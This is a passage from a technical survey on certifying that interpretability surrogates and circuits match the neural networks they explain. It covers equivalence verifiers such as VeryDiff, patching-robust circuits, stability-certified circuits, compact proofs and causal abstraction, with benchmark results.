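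A verifier can return three verdicts. It proves the claim if its upper bound on the difference between the two functions is within the tolerance on every part of the region. It refutes the claim if it finds an input in the region where running both functions gives a difference above the tolerance. It returns undecided if it runs out of time or memory before resolving every part. An undecided verdict is not even weak evidence of agreement, because the functions may differ in the unresolved parts.

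If the verifier runs out of time after proving agreement on some rectangles, the analyst can make those rectangles the regime. Unlike sampling tests, proofs need no correction for choosing the regime afterwards, so the analyst can try any number of regimes and report the largest one that passes.

### Why some queries remain undecided

Each unstable unit can be active or inactive, so 50 unstable units give up to 2^50 linear cases, or about 10^15. Probably no method avoids this growth in general, because deciding ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues prove the same for Top-1 equivalence.

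One counterexample refutes the claim that two functions agree throughout a region, and anyone can check it quickly by running both functions on it. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

Checking ε-equivalence can be this hard even when a large network is compared with a simple surrogate. A surrogate that always outputs 0 is ε-equivalent to a network exactly when the network's output stays between −ε and ε, and bounding the output of a single ReLU network is already known to be this hard.

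These results concern the worst case, and many queries are easy, as N and B were. An analyst should still expect some undecided queries, which a few more hours may not settle. An auditor can confirm a refutation quickly but may have to rerun the verifier to confirm a proof.

### Predicted classes and confidence

A tight bound on the difference between two functions does little to prove that they predict the same class. In the classifier version of the running example, A's score for "high" leads its score for "low" by 2A − 1, and B's lead is

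2B − 1 = (2A − 1) − 2(A − B).

On the square from 0 to 0.6, the zonotope bounds A − B between −1/6 and 0.2, so B's lead could be up to 0.4 lower than A's. To prove Top-1 equivalence, the verifier must show, among other things, that B's lead is nonnegative whenever A's is. The difference bound only shows that B's lead is at least −0.4 in that case, even though A and B predict the same class everywhere.

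A tighter bound wouldn't solve this. Where A's lead is 0, any allowed difference in the wrong direction would reverse the prediction. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification whichever type of bound it uses. In their experiments with pruned digit recognisers, tracking the difference reduced the number of Top-1 proofs from 895 to 885 on one benchmark and from 1,433 to 1,401 on another. The extra computation didn't produce useful bounds and left less time for splitting.

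The difference bound becomes useful if the claim covers only inputs where A's top class has a clear lead. The margin condition guarantees agreement when that lead is above 0.4, twice the largest difference. Teuber and colleagues express this requirement as a confidence level. They call two classifiers δ-Top-1 equivalent on a region if both predict the same class for every input in the region where the first classifier, the reference, gives some class a softmax probability of at least δ, with 0.5 ≤ δ < 1.

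Softmax is not linear, but the confidence condition implies a linear one. Let z_i be the logit of the class with probability at least δ. By the definition of softmax, e^(z_i) is at least δ times the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Moving the term for class i to the left gives

(1 − δ)·e^(z_i) ≥ δ · (sum of e^(z_j) over the other classes).

Every term in the sum is positive, so the inequality still holds if only one rival class j remains on the right. Taking logarithms then gives

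z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the required lead is about 2.2. VeryDiff adds this condition on the reference network to a linear program that computes the largest lead any other class can have in the second network. If this maximum is not positive for any pair of classes, the claim is proved.

If the two scores in the running example are logits and δ = 0.6, then whenever A is at least 60% confident, its predicted class leads by at least ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The difference bound, which could not prove Top-1 equivalence, limits the reduction in this lead to 0.4, so it proves that B predicts the same class.

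With two classes, the linear condition is equivalent to the confidence condition. With more classes, it also includes some less confident inputs. For example, a class that leads each of four others by 2.2 may have a probability as low as 69%. A proof remains valid because it covers more inputs than the claim requires, but an apparent counterexample may have less than 90% confidence. The analyst therefore has to compute the reference's confidence there before calling the claim refuted.

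A high threshold can also make the claim trivially true. On the square from 0 to 0.6, A's confidence never exceeds about 80%, so 0.9-Top-1 equivalence with A as the reference holds for any surrogate. A certificate should therefore include how much of the region has reference confidence at or above the threshold.

Two surrogates, A and B, may be confident on different inputs, so it also matters which model's confidence defines the region. One option is to use the confidence of the network being explained. If A and B each predict the network's class wherever the network is at least 90% confident, they also agree with each other there, so the certificate covers fidelity to the network as well as agreement.

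### What VeryDiff proved and failed to prove

Teuber and colleagues tested ε-equivalence between networks and pruned copies, which the developers of an earlier verifier, VeriPrune, had made by removing some of the units. One benchmark used 45 networks for advising pilots on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs, and a tolerance of 0.05. The other used a digit recogniser with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, and a tolerance of 1. The regions in this second benchmark allowed either small changes to every pixel of an image or arbitrary changes to between 15 and 24 pixels.

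They compared VeryDiff with two equivalence verifiers, NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, and with two general verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which received product networks. Each tool had two minutes per query. The undecided queries are those that remain after subtracting the proofs and refutations from the totals of 306 and 701:

| Tool | Collision avoidance: proved / refuted / undecided | Digits: proved / refuted / undecided |
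|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 / 153 / 3 | 352 / 62 / 287 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 / 150 / 35 | 175 / 110 / 416 |
| Marabou | 110 / 109 / 87 | 10 / 24 / 667 |
| NNEquiv | 37 / 142 / 127 | 0 / 103 / 598 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 / 3 / 287 | Not fully run |

VeryDiff proved the most claims on both benchmarks. On collision-avoidance queries that both tools in a comparison solved, it was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN and 141 times as fast as Marabou. On the digit benchmark, its median speedup over α,β-CROWN was 517-fold, but Teuber and colleagues warn that this may be exaggerated because α,β-CROWN was configured to spend 80% of its time refining its bounds.

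α,β-CROWN refuted more claims about the digits, probably because it includes dedicated techniques for finding counterexamples. It therefore makes sense to search for a counterexample with one tool before trying to prove the claim with another. Marabou also returned 13 counterexamples that turned out to be spurious, on queries where all the other tools had proved equivalence, so an analyst should always run both functions on a reported counterexample.

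When Teuber and colleagues turned off the differential zonotopes, the number of proofs on the digits fell from 352 to 23, but on collision avoidance it fell only from 150 to 149. Tracking the difference seems to matter most when there are many inputs. It also raised the number of proofs from 106 to 484, out of 3,200 queries, for copies trained further after pruning.

NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison because its code checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted class. On this weaker property, VeryDiff proved 169 collision-avoidance queries and NeuroDiff proved 121. For digit queries, VeryDiff proved 457 and NeuroDiff proved 410. The digit networks in this comparison had up to three hidden layers of 1,024 units.

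Claims about larger parts of the input space were much harder to prove. Teuber and colleagues trained classifiers with 16 inputs and 40 to 160 hidden units to sort particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider into five classes. They tested whether these were δ-Top-1 equivalent to pruned and retrained copies on regions that extended up to three standard deviations from the mean of each input. They found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries. VeryDiff proved equivalence for 77, and α,β-CROWN for 18. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, since pruning had badly damaged several copies. One network's accuracy fell from 75% to 46% when it lost 30% of its units.

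For one copy with 10% of its units removed, VeryDiff proved 0.9-Top-1 equivalence in 300 seconds. Without differential zonotopes, it covered only 19% of the input space in ten minutes. Differential zonotopes helped less when the threshold was very close to 1. In tests on rice-variety classifiers, they also helped less when the two networks' weights differed more. For both families, the advantage was smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

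### Which surrogates can be encoded

Comparing two linear surrogates doesn't require a verifier. Their difference is linear, so its largest value on a rectangular region is at a corner. For A = s and C = 0.98s, the difference is 0.02s, which reaches 0.024 at (0.6, 0.6).

The analyst can compare a linear surrogate with a network by writing the surrogate as a ReLU network, using the identity s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). The same identity turns B into a network with three hidden units.

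A decision tree divides the input space into rectangular boxes, one per leaf, and gives a constant answer in each. The boxes of two eight-leaf trees have at most 64 intersections, and comparing the two constants in each intersection decides exactly whether the trees are equivalent. In an ensemble, the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so a query may again be intractable. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't reproduce the jumps in a tree's output at the tree's thresholds. The analyst can instead check, with one query per leaf, whether the network stays within ε of the leaf's constant throughout its box.

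Small feed-forward ReLU networks fit directly into a product network. VeryDiff is more restrictive because it requires both networks to have the same number of layers, though it can pad a narrower layer with zeros. According to Athavale and colleagues, it supports only pairs where the second network is made from the first by changing its weights or replacing its activation functions with polynomials. Two surrogates trained separately to imitate the same network usually won't meet this condition. Even if they have the same shape, their units need not correspond, so W1 − W2 is large and tracking the difference may gain little. A general verifier and a product network are the better choice for such pairs. Differential verification is better suited to two circuits taken from the same network, because they share most of their weights.

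### Larger models and rounding errors

Athavale and colleagues used differential zonotopes to check whether a single network gives consistent predictions for nearby inputs whenever it is confident. Their tool handled networks with up to 561 inputs and either 500 ReLU units or six layers of 50, while the previous best method had reached 15 units. These networks are large enough for many surrogates but far smaller than a language model. Transformers also multiply activations together and use softmax inside the network, so they are not piecewise linear and fall outside the format VeryDiff requires.

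Most work on the equivalence of large models checks whether two programs carry out the same calculation. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) concerns implementations of one model in different software frameworks, and related methods apply rewriting rules to check whether two computation graphs are equivalent. These methods aren't suited to surrogates such as A and B, which are different formulas that agree on part of the input space.

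When exact verification is intractable, a probabilistic method may still give a result. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a probabilistic mode to a general verification tool. This mode uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that calibrates bounds on sampled data. A certificate that relies on it needs to include an error probability, just like one based on sampling.

Even an exact proof usually describes functions of real numbers, while computers round the result of almost every operation. For example, two linear surrogates that both compute x1 + x2 + x3 are equal in real arithmetic. But at (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) in standard double precision, a surrogate that adds x1 and x2 first returns 0.6000000000000001, and one that adds x2 and x3 first returns 0.6. With a tolerance of 0, the computed outputs disagree even though algebra proves that the surrogates agree.

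Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that no available equivalence verifier has a principled argument that its results are sound under floating-point arithmetic. Some tools round their bounds outwards to be safe, but this doesn't account for rounding when the networks run. The number format can also change the verdict. In *EquivFusion* (2026), a solver compared a PyTorch model with a hardware circuit that implements it, and proved them equivalent with 8-bit outputs but not with 32-bit outputs.

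An analyst can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger claim than the certificate needs. If rounding changes each function's output by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact outputs differ by at most 0.098 supports a certified tolerance of 0.1. For predicted classes, the analyst can prove that the second classifier's lead exceeds any change that rounding could cause. Either way, the certificate should include the number format and the source of the rounding error bound.

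## Certifying circuits against the network they explain

Surrogates A and B are formulas, so anyone can compute their outputs. A circuit is only part of a network, so computing its output requires choosing what the rest of the network contributes.

### How patching turns a circuit into a function

The network N has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(s) and h2 = ReLU(s − 1), and outputs h1 − h2. Suppose an analyst claims that a circuit of h1 alone explains the output for small inputs. To run this circuit, the analyst must replace h2 with a number. Patching h2 with zero gives ReLU(s). Patching it with its mean, which is 1/6 when x1 and x2 vary uniformly between 0 and 1, gives ReLU(s) − 1/6.

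On the square where both inputs run from 0 to 0.5, N equals s. The zero-patched circuit is exact there, while the mean-patched circuit is off by 1/6 at every point. With a tolerance of 0.1, only the zero-patched circuit is faithful on this square, although both circuits keep the same unit.

The patch can also come from another input. At (0.3, 0.3) the network outputs 0.6, but the circuit outputs 0.4 if h2 is patched with 0.2, its value at (0.6, 0.6). A circuit is therefore a function of two arguments, the input and the patch, and its regime has to specify which values of each are allowed.

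### Input-robust and patching-robust circuits

Let f be the network, and let f_C(x | α) be the output of circuit C on input x when the components outside C have the values α. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines one guarantee for each argument of f_C. Let Z be a continuous region of inputs, such as a set of small balls around known images, and let δ be the tolerance.

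- C is input-robust if, for one fixed patch α, |f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in Z.
- C is patching-robust if, at each of a few reference inputs x, |f_C(x | α) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every patch α that the network itself produces on some input in Z.

A circuit can be patching-robust without being input-robust with zero patching. The circuit h1 is an example at a tolerance of 0.1, on the region where s lies between 1.5 and 1.6. The network outputs 1 there. If h2 is set to zero, the circuit outputs s, so its error is at least 0.5 and it is not input-robust. If h2 instead takes its value from another input in the region, with sum s′, the circuit outputs s − (s′ − 1), which is within 0.1 of the network's output, so it is patching-robust.

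A verifier needs a different paired encoding for each property. For input robustness, Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into a product network. In the copy, they set the components missing from the circuit to the chosen patch values.

For patching robustness, the two halves receive different inputs. The full network runs on z, which ranges over Z, and the circuit's copy runs on the fixed reference input x. Extra connections carry the activations of the non-circuit components from the full network into the circuit's copy, so all patched values come from the same z and the verifier doesn't test combinations that the network never produces. The verifier compares the copy's output with f(x), which is computed beforehand. To certify both properties at once, Hadad and colleagues use three branches. The network and the circuit run on a shared input, and a second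 copy of the network supplies the patches.

### Searching with a verified test

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, from the last layer to the first. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit meets the tolerance. The final circuit is therefore certified, but a smaller one may exist.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, using one unit per term. With zero patching and a tolerance of 0, removing either ReLU unit makes the circuit unfaithful, because the output becomes 0 or 2x. Removing both leaves the correct output, x. A search that removes units one at a time therefore stops at the full network and never finds the one-unit circuit. The example also shows that adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful.

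The test is monotonic if adding components can never break fidelity, and the search then ends with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed without failing the test. Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined test is monotonic if the patches come from a region that contains all the tested inputs and if any values that components can take individually can also occur together. Roughly, restoring a component cannot break fidelity because the component takes a value that the test had already allowed as a patch.

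The second condition is hard to meet. On the square from 0 to 0.6, h2 can be 0.2 and h1 can be 0, but not at the same input. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer's values determine the second's, so the condition fails if any unit in the second layer varies over the region. An analyst could avoid this problem by letting each patched unit take any value in its interval, computed by interval arithmetic from the intervals of the units that feed it. Any value a restored unit computes then lies in its interval, so the test is monotonic. This test is harder to pass, so it would probably leave larger circuits.

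Monotonicity has limited importance for comparing circuits. Without it, the certificate of fidelity still holds and only the claim of minimality is lost. Minimal circuits may also differ even when monotonicity holds. In another example from Hadad and colleagues, a Boolean network outputs x2. One component computes x2 directly, while two others compute x1 and "exactly one of x1 and x2", which together also determine x2. The single component and the pair are both circuits that cannot lose a part, and they agree on every input but share no components.

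### What the experiments found

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on TaxiNet, a network that estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft, and on three image classifiers, which recognise everyday objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which detect local image patterns, for the other three networks. Each circuit had to explain a batch of three inputs that the network handled well, and each task had at least 100 batches.

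They compared two versions of the search. The sampling-based version checked a removal only on the three inputs themselves. The verified version checked it on every input in a small ball around each of the three, using α,β-CROWN. Both used zero patching. Afterwards, the verifier checked whether the sampling-based circuits also stayed within the tolerance throughout the balls:

| Task | Sampling-based: size | Held over the region | Time | Verified: size | Time |
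|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits held in every case because the search accepts only proved removals. They had at most about three more components on average, but on CIFAR-10 the search took nearly 13,000 times as long.

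The low percentages show that agreement on three inputs is weak evidence of agreement in the balls around them. The sampling-based search tested no other points in the balls, so its results don't rule out sampling in general. If it had tested a few hundred random points at each step, its circuits would probably have held more often, though without a proof.

The results also depend on the size of the region. On MNIST, increasing the radius of the balls from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the share of sampling-based circuits that held from 19.2% to zero. The verified circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons in the hidden and output layers, and a circuit that keeps most of the network explains little, although it is easy to certify.

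For classifiers, the main test compared only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 for GTSRB. The other logits could change by any amount, so these certificates do not guarantee that the circuit and the network predict the same class. On MNIST, the verified circuits needed 28.1 neurons when Hadad and colleagues instead required every logit to stay within a tolerance of 4, and 12.0 when they required the correct class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up. Of the sampling-based circuits, 73% met this second requirement.

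The second experiment concerned patching robustness. Here the ordinary searches used zero or mean patching, and the verifier then tested their circuits with every patch that the network could produce in the region:

| Task | Zero patching: size, held | Mean patching: size, held | Verified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 715 s |
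| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 176 s |

All the verified circuits held again. On MNIST they were also smaller than the others, plausibly because activations from nearby inputs disturb the network less than zeros or overall means do. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker, since the circuits kept about 65 of the network's 72 filters under a tighter tolerance of 0.1. The percentages also exclude cases that the verifier could not decide in time, which were 31% for CIFAR-10. Counting those cases, the CIFAR-10 figure for zero patching would be between 32% (if none held) and 63% (if all did).

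### From two certificates to agreement between circuits

Hadad and colleagues certify each circuit against its network, not against another circuit. As with surrogates, if two circuits are both within δ of the network on the same regime, they are within 2δ of each other by the triangle bound. With the tolerance of 2 from the first experiment, two verified circuits could differ by as much as 4 in the logit of the correct class. If their other logits match, a difference of 4 changes the odds of the correct class by a factor of about 55.

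Two circuits certified around different images may have no region in common, in which case the bound doesn't apply. If one circuit is input-robust and the other is only patching-robust, the bound applies only at reference inputs in the first circuit's region.

A direct query on the pair can give a tighter bound than the triangle bound. For example, two versions of the circuit h1 can be compared on the square from 0 to 0.6, one with h2 patched to 0 and the other with h2 patched to 0.1. Their outputs are ReLU(s) and ReLU(s) − 0.1. Since h2 ranges from 0 to 0.2 on this square, the first circuit is within 0.2 of the network and the second within 0.1, so the triangle bound is 0.3. A direct query on a product network built from the two circuits shows that they always differ by exactly 0.1. However, this query leaves out the original network, so it supports no claim about fidelity.

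If the patches vary, the direct query must specify whether both circuits take them from the same input. Two identical copies of the circuit h1 always agree on this square when they share patches, but their outputs can differ by as much as 0.2 when the patches are separate. The 2δ bound covers both cases if each circuit's certificate holds for every allowed patch.

### Certifying which components the circuit contains

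Even when a circuit provably matches its network, the search might have found a different circuit from slightly different examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Its method works with any circuit discovery algorithm that takes a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and returns a list of components.

The method deletes each example with probability p, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. If a statistical test shows that the algorithm selects a component with probability above a threshold τ, the method includes the component in the circuit. If the test shows that the algorithm omits it with probability above τ, the method certifies the component as outside the circuit. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

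The guarantee covers any r edits to the set of examples, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. An edit can affect a run only if the edited example survives the random deletion. All r edited examples disappear with probability p^r, so the edits can change the probability of selection by at most 1 − p^r. A component selected with probability above τ therefore keeps a majority as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives

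r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95, r is 1 when p = 0.6 and 59 when p = 0.99. In the experiments, the guarantee had a confidence of 99.9%.

Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that the decision to include or exclude a component stays the same after the edits, but they prove only that the majority decision stays the same. Suppose the algorithm selects a component in 96% of runs, and one edit reduces this to 60%. A majority of runs still select the component, but if rerun on the edited examples with τ = 0.95, the method would abstain and omit it.

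The method is much cheaper than verification because it can compute a score for each example once and reuse it in every run. For ResNet-101, a large image classifier, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 seconds for a single ordinary run. Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and tested them on ordinary images and on images that differed from those used in the search. The table gives the accuracy of each circuit at its best size, with the share of components it kept:

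| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70% kept) | 95% (34% kept) |
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen to mislead classifiers | 7% | 60% (40% kept) | 94% (34% kept) |
| OOD-CV: unusual poses, backgrounds and weather | 20% | 73% (40% kept) | 93% (27% kept) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred images | 57% | 72% (70% kept) | 92% (42% kept) |

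The guarantee does not cover these measured gains. The ImageNet images were also used to find the circuits, and choosing the best size for each test set favours both kinds of circuit. On a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, the certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy. For GPT-2 small, both kinds reached 100% on three language tasks, but the certified circuits used fewer connections. On a task about completing a range of years, they kept 1% of the connections, while the ordinary circuits kept 4%. On altered prompts for the hardest task, the certified circuit reached 91%, the ordinary one 85% and the full model 79%.

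On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the network 7%, so on at least 87% of the images the circuit was right and the network was wrong. The circuits' high accuracy here is therefore evidence against their fidelity, because their answers usually differ from the network's. The accuracy is also easier to achieve than it looks, because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

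Stability does not establish fidelity, because a discovery algorithm that ignored its examples and always returned the same components would be stable under any number of edits. The largest guarantees come fairly close to this case. With 100 prompts and a deletion probability of p = 0.99, each run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. An analyst who wants both properties can first use this method to select the components, then certify the resulting circuit's outputs against the network with a separate test or proof.

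### Judging an explanation by what it helps to prove

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced a different way to assess an explanation of a network's mechanism. They used the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then considered how close the bound was to the true accuracy and how long the proof was.

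Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound holds for any weights. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound low, but not false.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each integer as to the one just below it, and to copy whatever they attended to. The simplest proof ignores this mechanism and runs the network on all 64^4 sequences, or about 16.8 million. A shorter one checks separately how the network directs its attention and how it copies, using only sequences with at most three different integers. It assumes the worst about the order of the integers. Other proofs rely on the explanation for still more steps:

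| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check attention and copying separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second but loses 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism. They also report suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds.

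These proofs assume that the parts of the network the explanation does not cover take the values that would reduce accuracy the most. This amounts to patching those parts with worst-case values instead of zero or a mean, and the possible error grows with the number of unexplained parts. As in a chain of surrogates, ten errors of up to 0.01 could total 0.1, whereas independent random errors of that typical size would total only about 0.03. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key obstacle.

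A bound on accuracy can also certify fidelity. The rule "return the largest integer" is a surrogate that is always correct on this task, so a network proved to be at least 95.3% accurate matches it on at least 95.3% of sequences. By the union bound, two such networks give the same answer on at least 90.6% of sequences. These bounds hold with certainty, but only for the chosen input distribution, and they do not identify the sequences on which the outputs differ.

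One explanation of a network ranks above another if it gives a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. If one explanation has the shorter proof and the other gives the tighter bound, the choice depends on how much accuracy the analyst would give up for simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it.

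According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later studies proved useful bounds for a transformer trained on modular addition and for networks trained on more general group operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. Researchers wrote these proofs by hand, which the paper calls the key bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores deriving the proofs instead from a sparse crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes a network's activations as combinations of a small number of features.

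## Checking whether matching outputs come from matching mechanisms

Two explanations of a network can predict the same output for every possible input and still describe different computations. Comparing more outputs can't distinguish them, so the analyst has to change activations inside the network and see which explanation predicts the result.

### Two accounts of one small network

Take the two hidden units of N, h1 = ReLU(s) and h2 = ReLU(s − 1), double the weight on h2, and allow x1 and x2 to be only 0 or 1. The new network is

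X = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1).

It outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes exclusive or (XOR). Outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and all others count as 0.

Two analysts agree on what the hidden units represent. The unit h1 is positive when at least one input is 1 (condition p), and h2 is positive when both inputs are 1 (condition q). The analysts disagree about how the network combines p and q. One says it computes "p and not q", and the other says it computes "exactly one of p and q".

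| Run | p | q | X | "p and not q" | "Exactly one of p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0), with h2 patched from (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The explanations "p and not q" and "exactly one of p and q" agree on every input. They differ only when p is 0 and q is 1. No input can produce this combination, because q means that both inputs are 1 and p means that at least one is. Patching h2 does produce it. The network then outputs −2, which counts as 0, as "p and not q" predicts, while "exactly one of p and q" wrongly predicts 1.

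This kind of patch is called an interchange intervention. The base is the input the network runs on, and the source is the input that supplies the patch. Four inputs allow only four comparisons of outputs, but 16 pairs of base and source for each hidden unit. The regime of a claim about mechanism is therefore a set of these pairs and a list of the components to swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the account and the network give the same answer. For either hidden unit, the wrong account fails on one pair in 16, so its IIA is 94%. An analyst who tests ten random pairs will miss the failure about half the time.

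The accounts differ only about a state that never occurs in normal operation, so the difference doesn't matter if the claim concerns only ordinary runs. But people often want a mechanistic explanation so that they can predict what happens when someone edits or removes a component, and an edit can easily produce combinations that no input does.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a network satisfy the usual criteria. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on Boolean functions such as XOR, and tested two strategies for building explanations.

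In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and kept those that computed the function perfectly. They then worked through each circuit layer by layer, listing the logic gates consistent with each neuron's activations. The "what-then-where" strategy starts with a candidate algorithm. They searched for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithm's intermediate variables and required an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

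One XOR network with two hidden layers of three units contained 85 perfect circuits. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. Méloux and colleagues also tried the other strategy, which starts with candidate algorithms and looks for them in the network. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them, with perfect matches for both. Mechanistic explanations are therefore non-identifiable under these criteria, meaning the criteria do not single out one explanation.

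Some of these explanations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. Two of them assign the same gates to every hidden neuron and differ only at the output, which is "not a" in one and "b and not a" in the other, where a and b are the labels of the neurons in the previous layer. The two formulas give different results only when a and b are both 0, which no input produces, so these interpretations are in the same position as the two accounts of X. Other interpretations place the boundary between 0 and 1 at a different activation, so the same neuron computes "not both inputs" in one interpretation and "neither input" in another.

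Interventions could eliminate some of these alternatives, but probably not all. A network of this depth could implement 56 formulas for XOR under the study's assumptions, and four of them passed the what-then-where test.

As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

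Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, so if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This suggests the problem isn't limited to Boolean tasks, although the layers they could search were only three units wide.

### Causal abstraction and the choice of map

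The what-then-where strategy relies on a formal standard called causal abstraction. A high-level algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each intervention on the algorithm's variables has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. Determining which interventions correspond requires a translation between the algorithm and the network. For X, the labels p and q are the translation, and "p and not q" correctly predicts the effect of every swap.

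Larger networks often spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's.

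In practice, these tests use only values that some input can produce, and they try only a sample of the possible pairs of base and source inputs. A perfect score therefore doesn't show what would happen with untested pairs or with values that no input produces. If the test swaps one variable at a time, the score also doesn't show the effect of swapping several together.

The score also depends on which maps the analyst allows. With h1 and h2 as coordinates, the account "exactly one of p and q" fails on X. But if the analyst allows any invertible map, they can choose one that keeps the usual labels on ordinary inputs and converts the unused combination, p = 0 and q = 1, into the activations h1 = 3 and h2 = 1. The network outputs 1 for those activations, so the wrong account now matches it on every swap and has an IIA of 100%.

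No linear map can do this. The wrong account requires an answer of 1 in two swapped runs: (0, 0) with q from (1, 1), and (1, 1) with q from (0, 0). X's output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, so under a linear map it is also a weighted sum of the new coordinates. The swapped runs contain the same coordinate values as the two ordinary runs, paired differently, so their outputs have the same total. That total is 0, so the swapped outputs can't both be above 0.5.

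Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unrestricted maps have this problem in general. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables;
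- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network when the swapped values come from actual inputs. This is because swaps create new combinations of coordinates, and an unrestricted map can convert each combination into activations that produce the output the algorithm would give.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task at all. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. With non-linear maps, models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%, so the maps must have supplied most of the apparent mechanism. For the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

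There is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and researchers who use only linear maps could miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They point out that the same trade-off arose in an earlier debate about probes, which are models trained to read information from activations, and was never resolved. A certificate based on causal abstraction should therefore state the class of maps used. Reporting the score that the same class achieves on a network with random weights would also help.

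### Are prediction and control enough?

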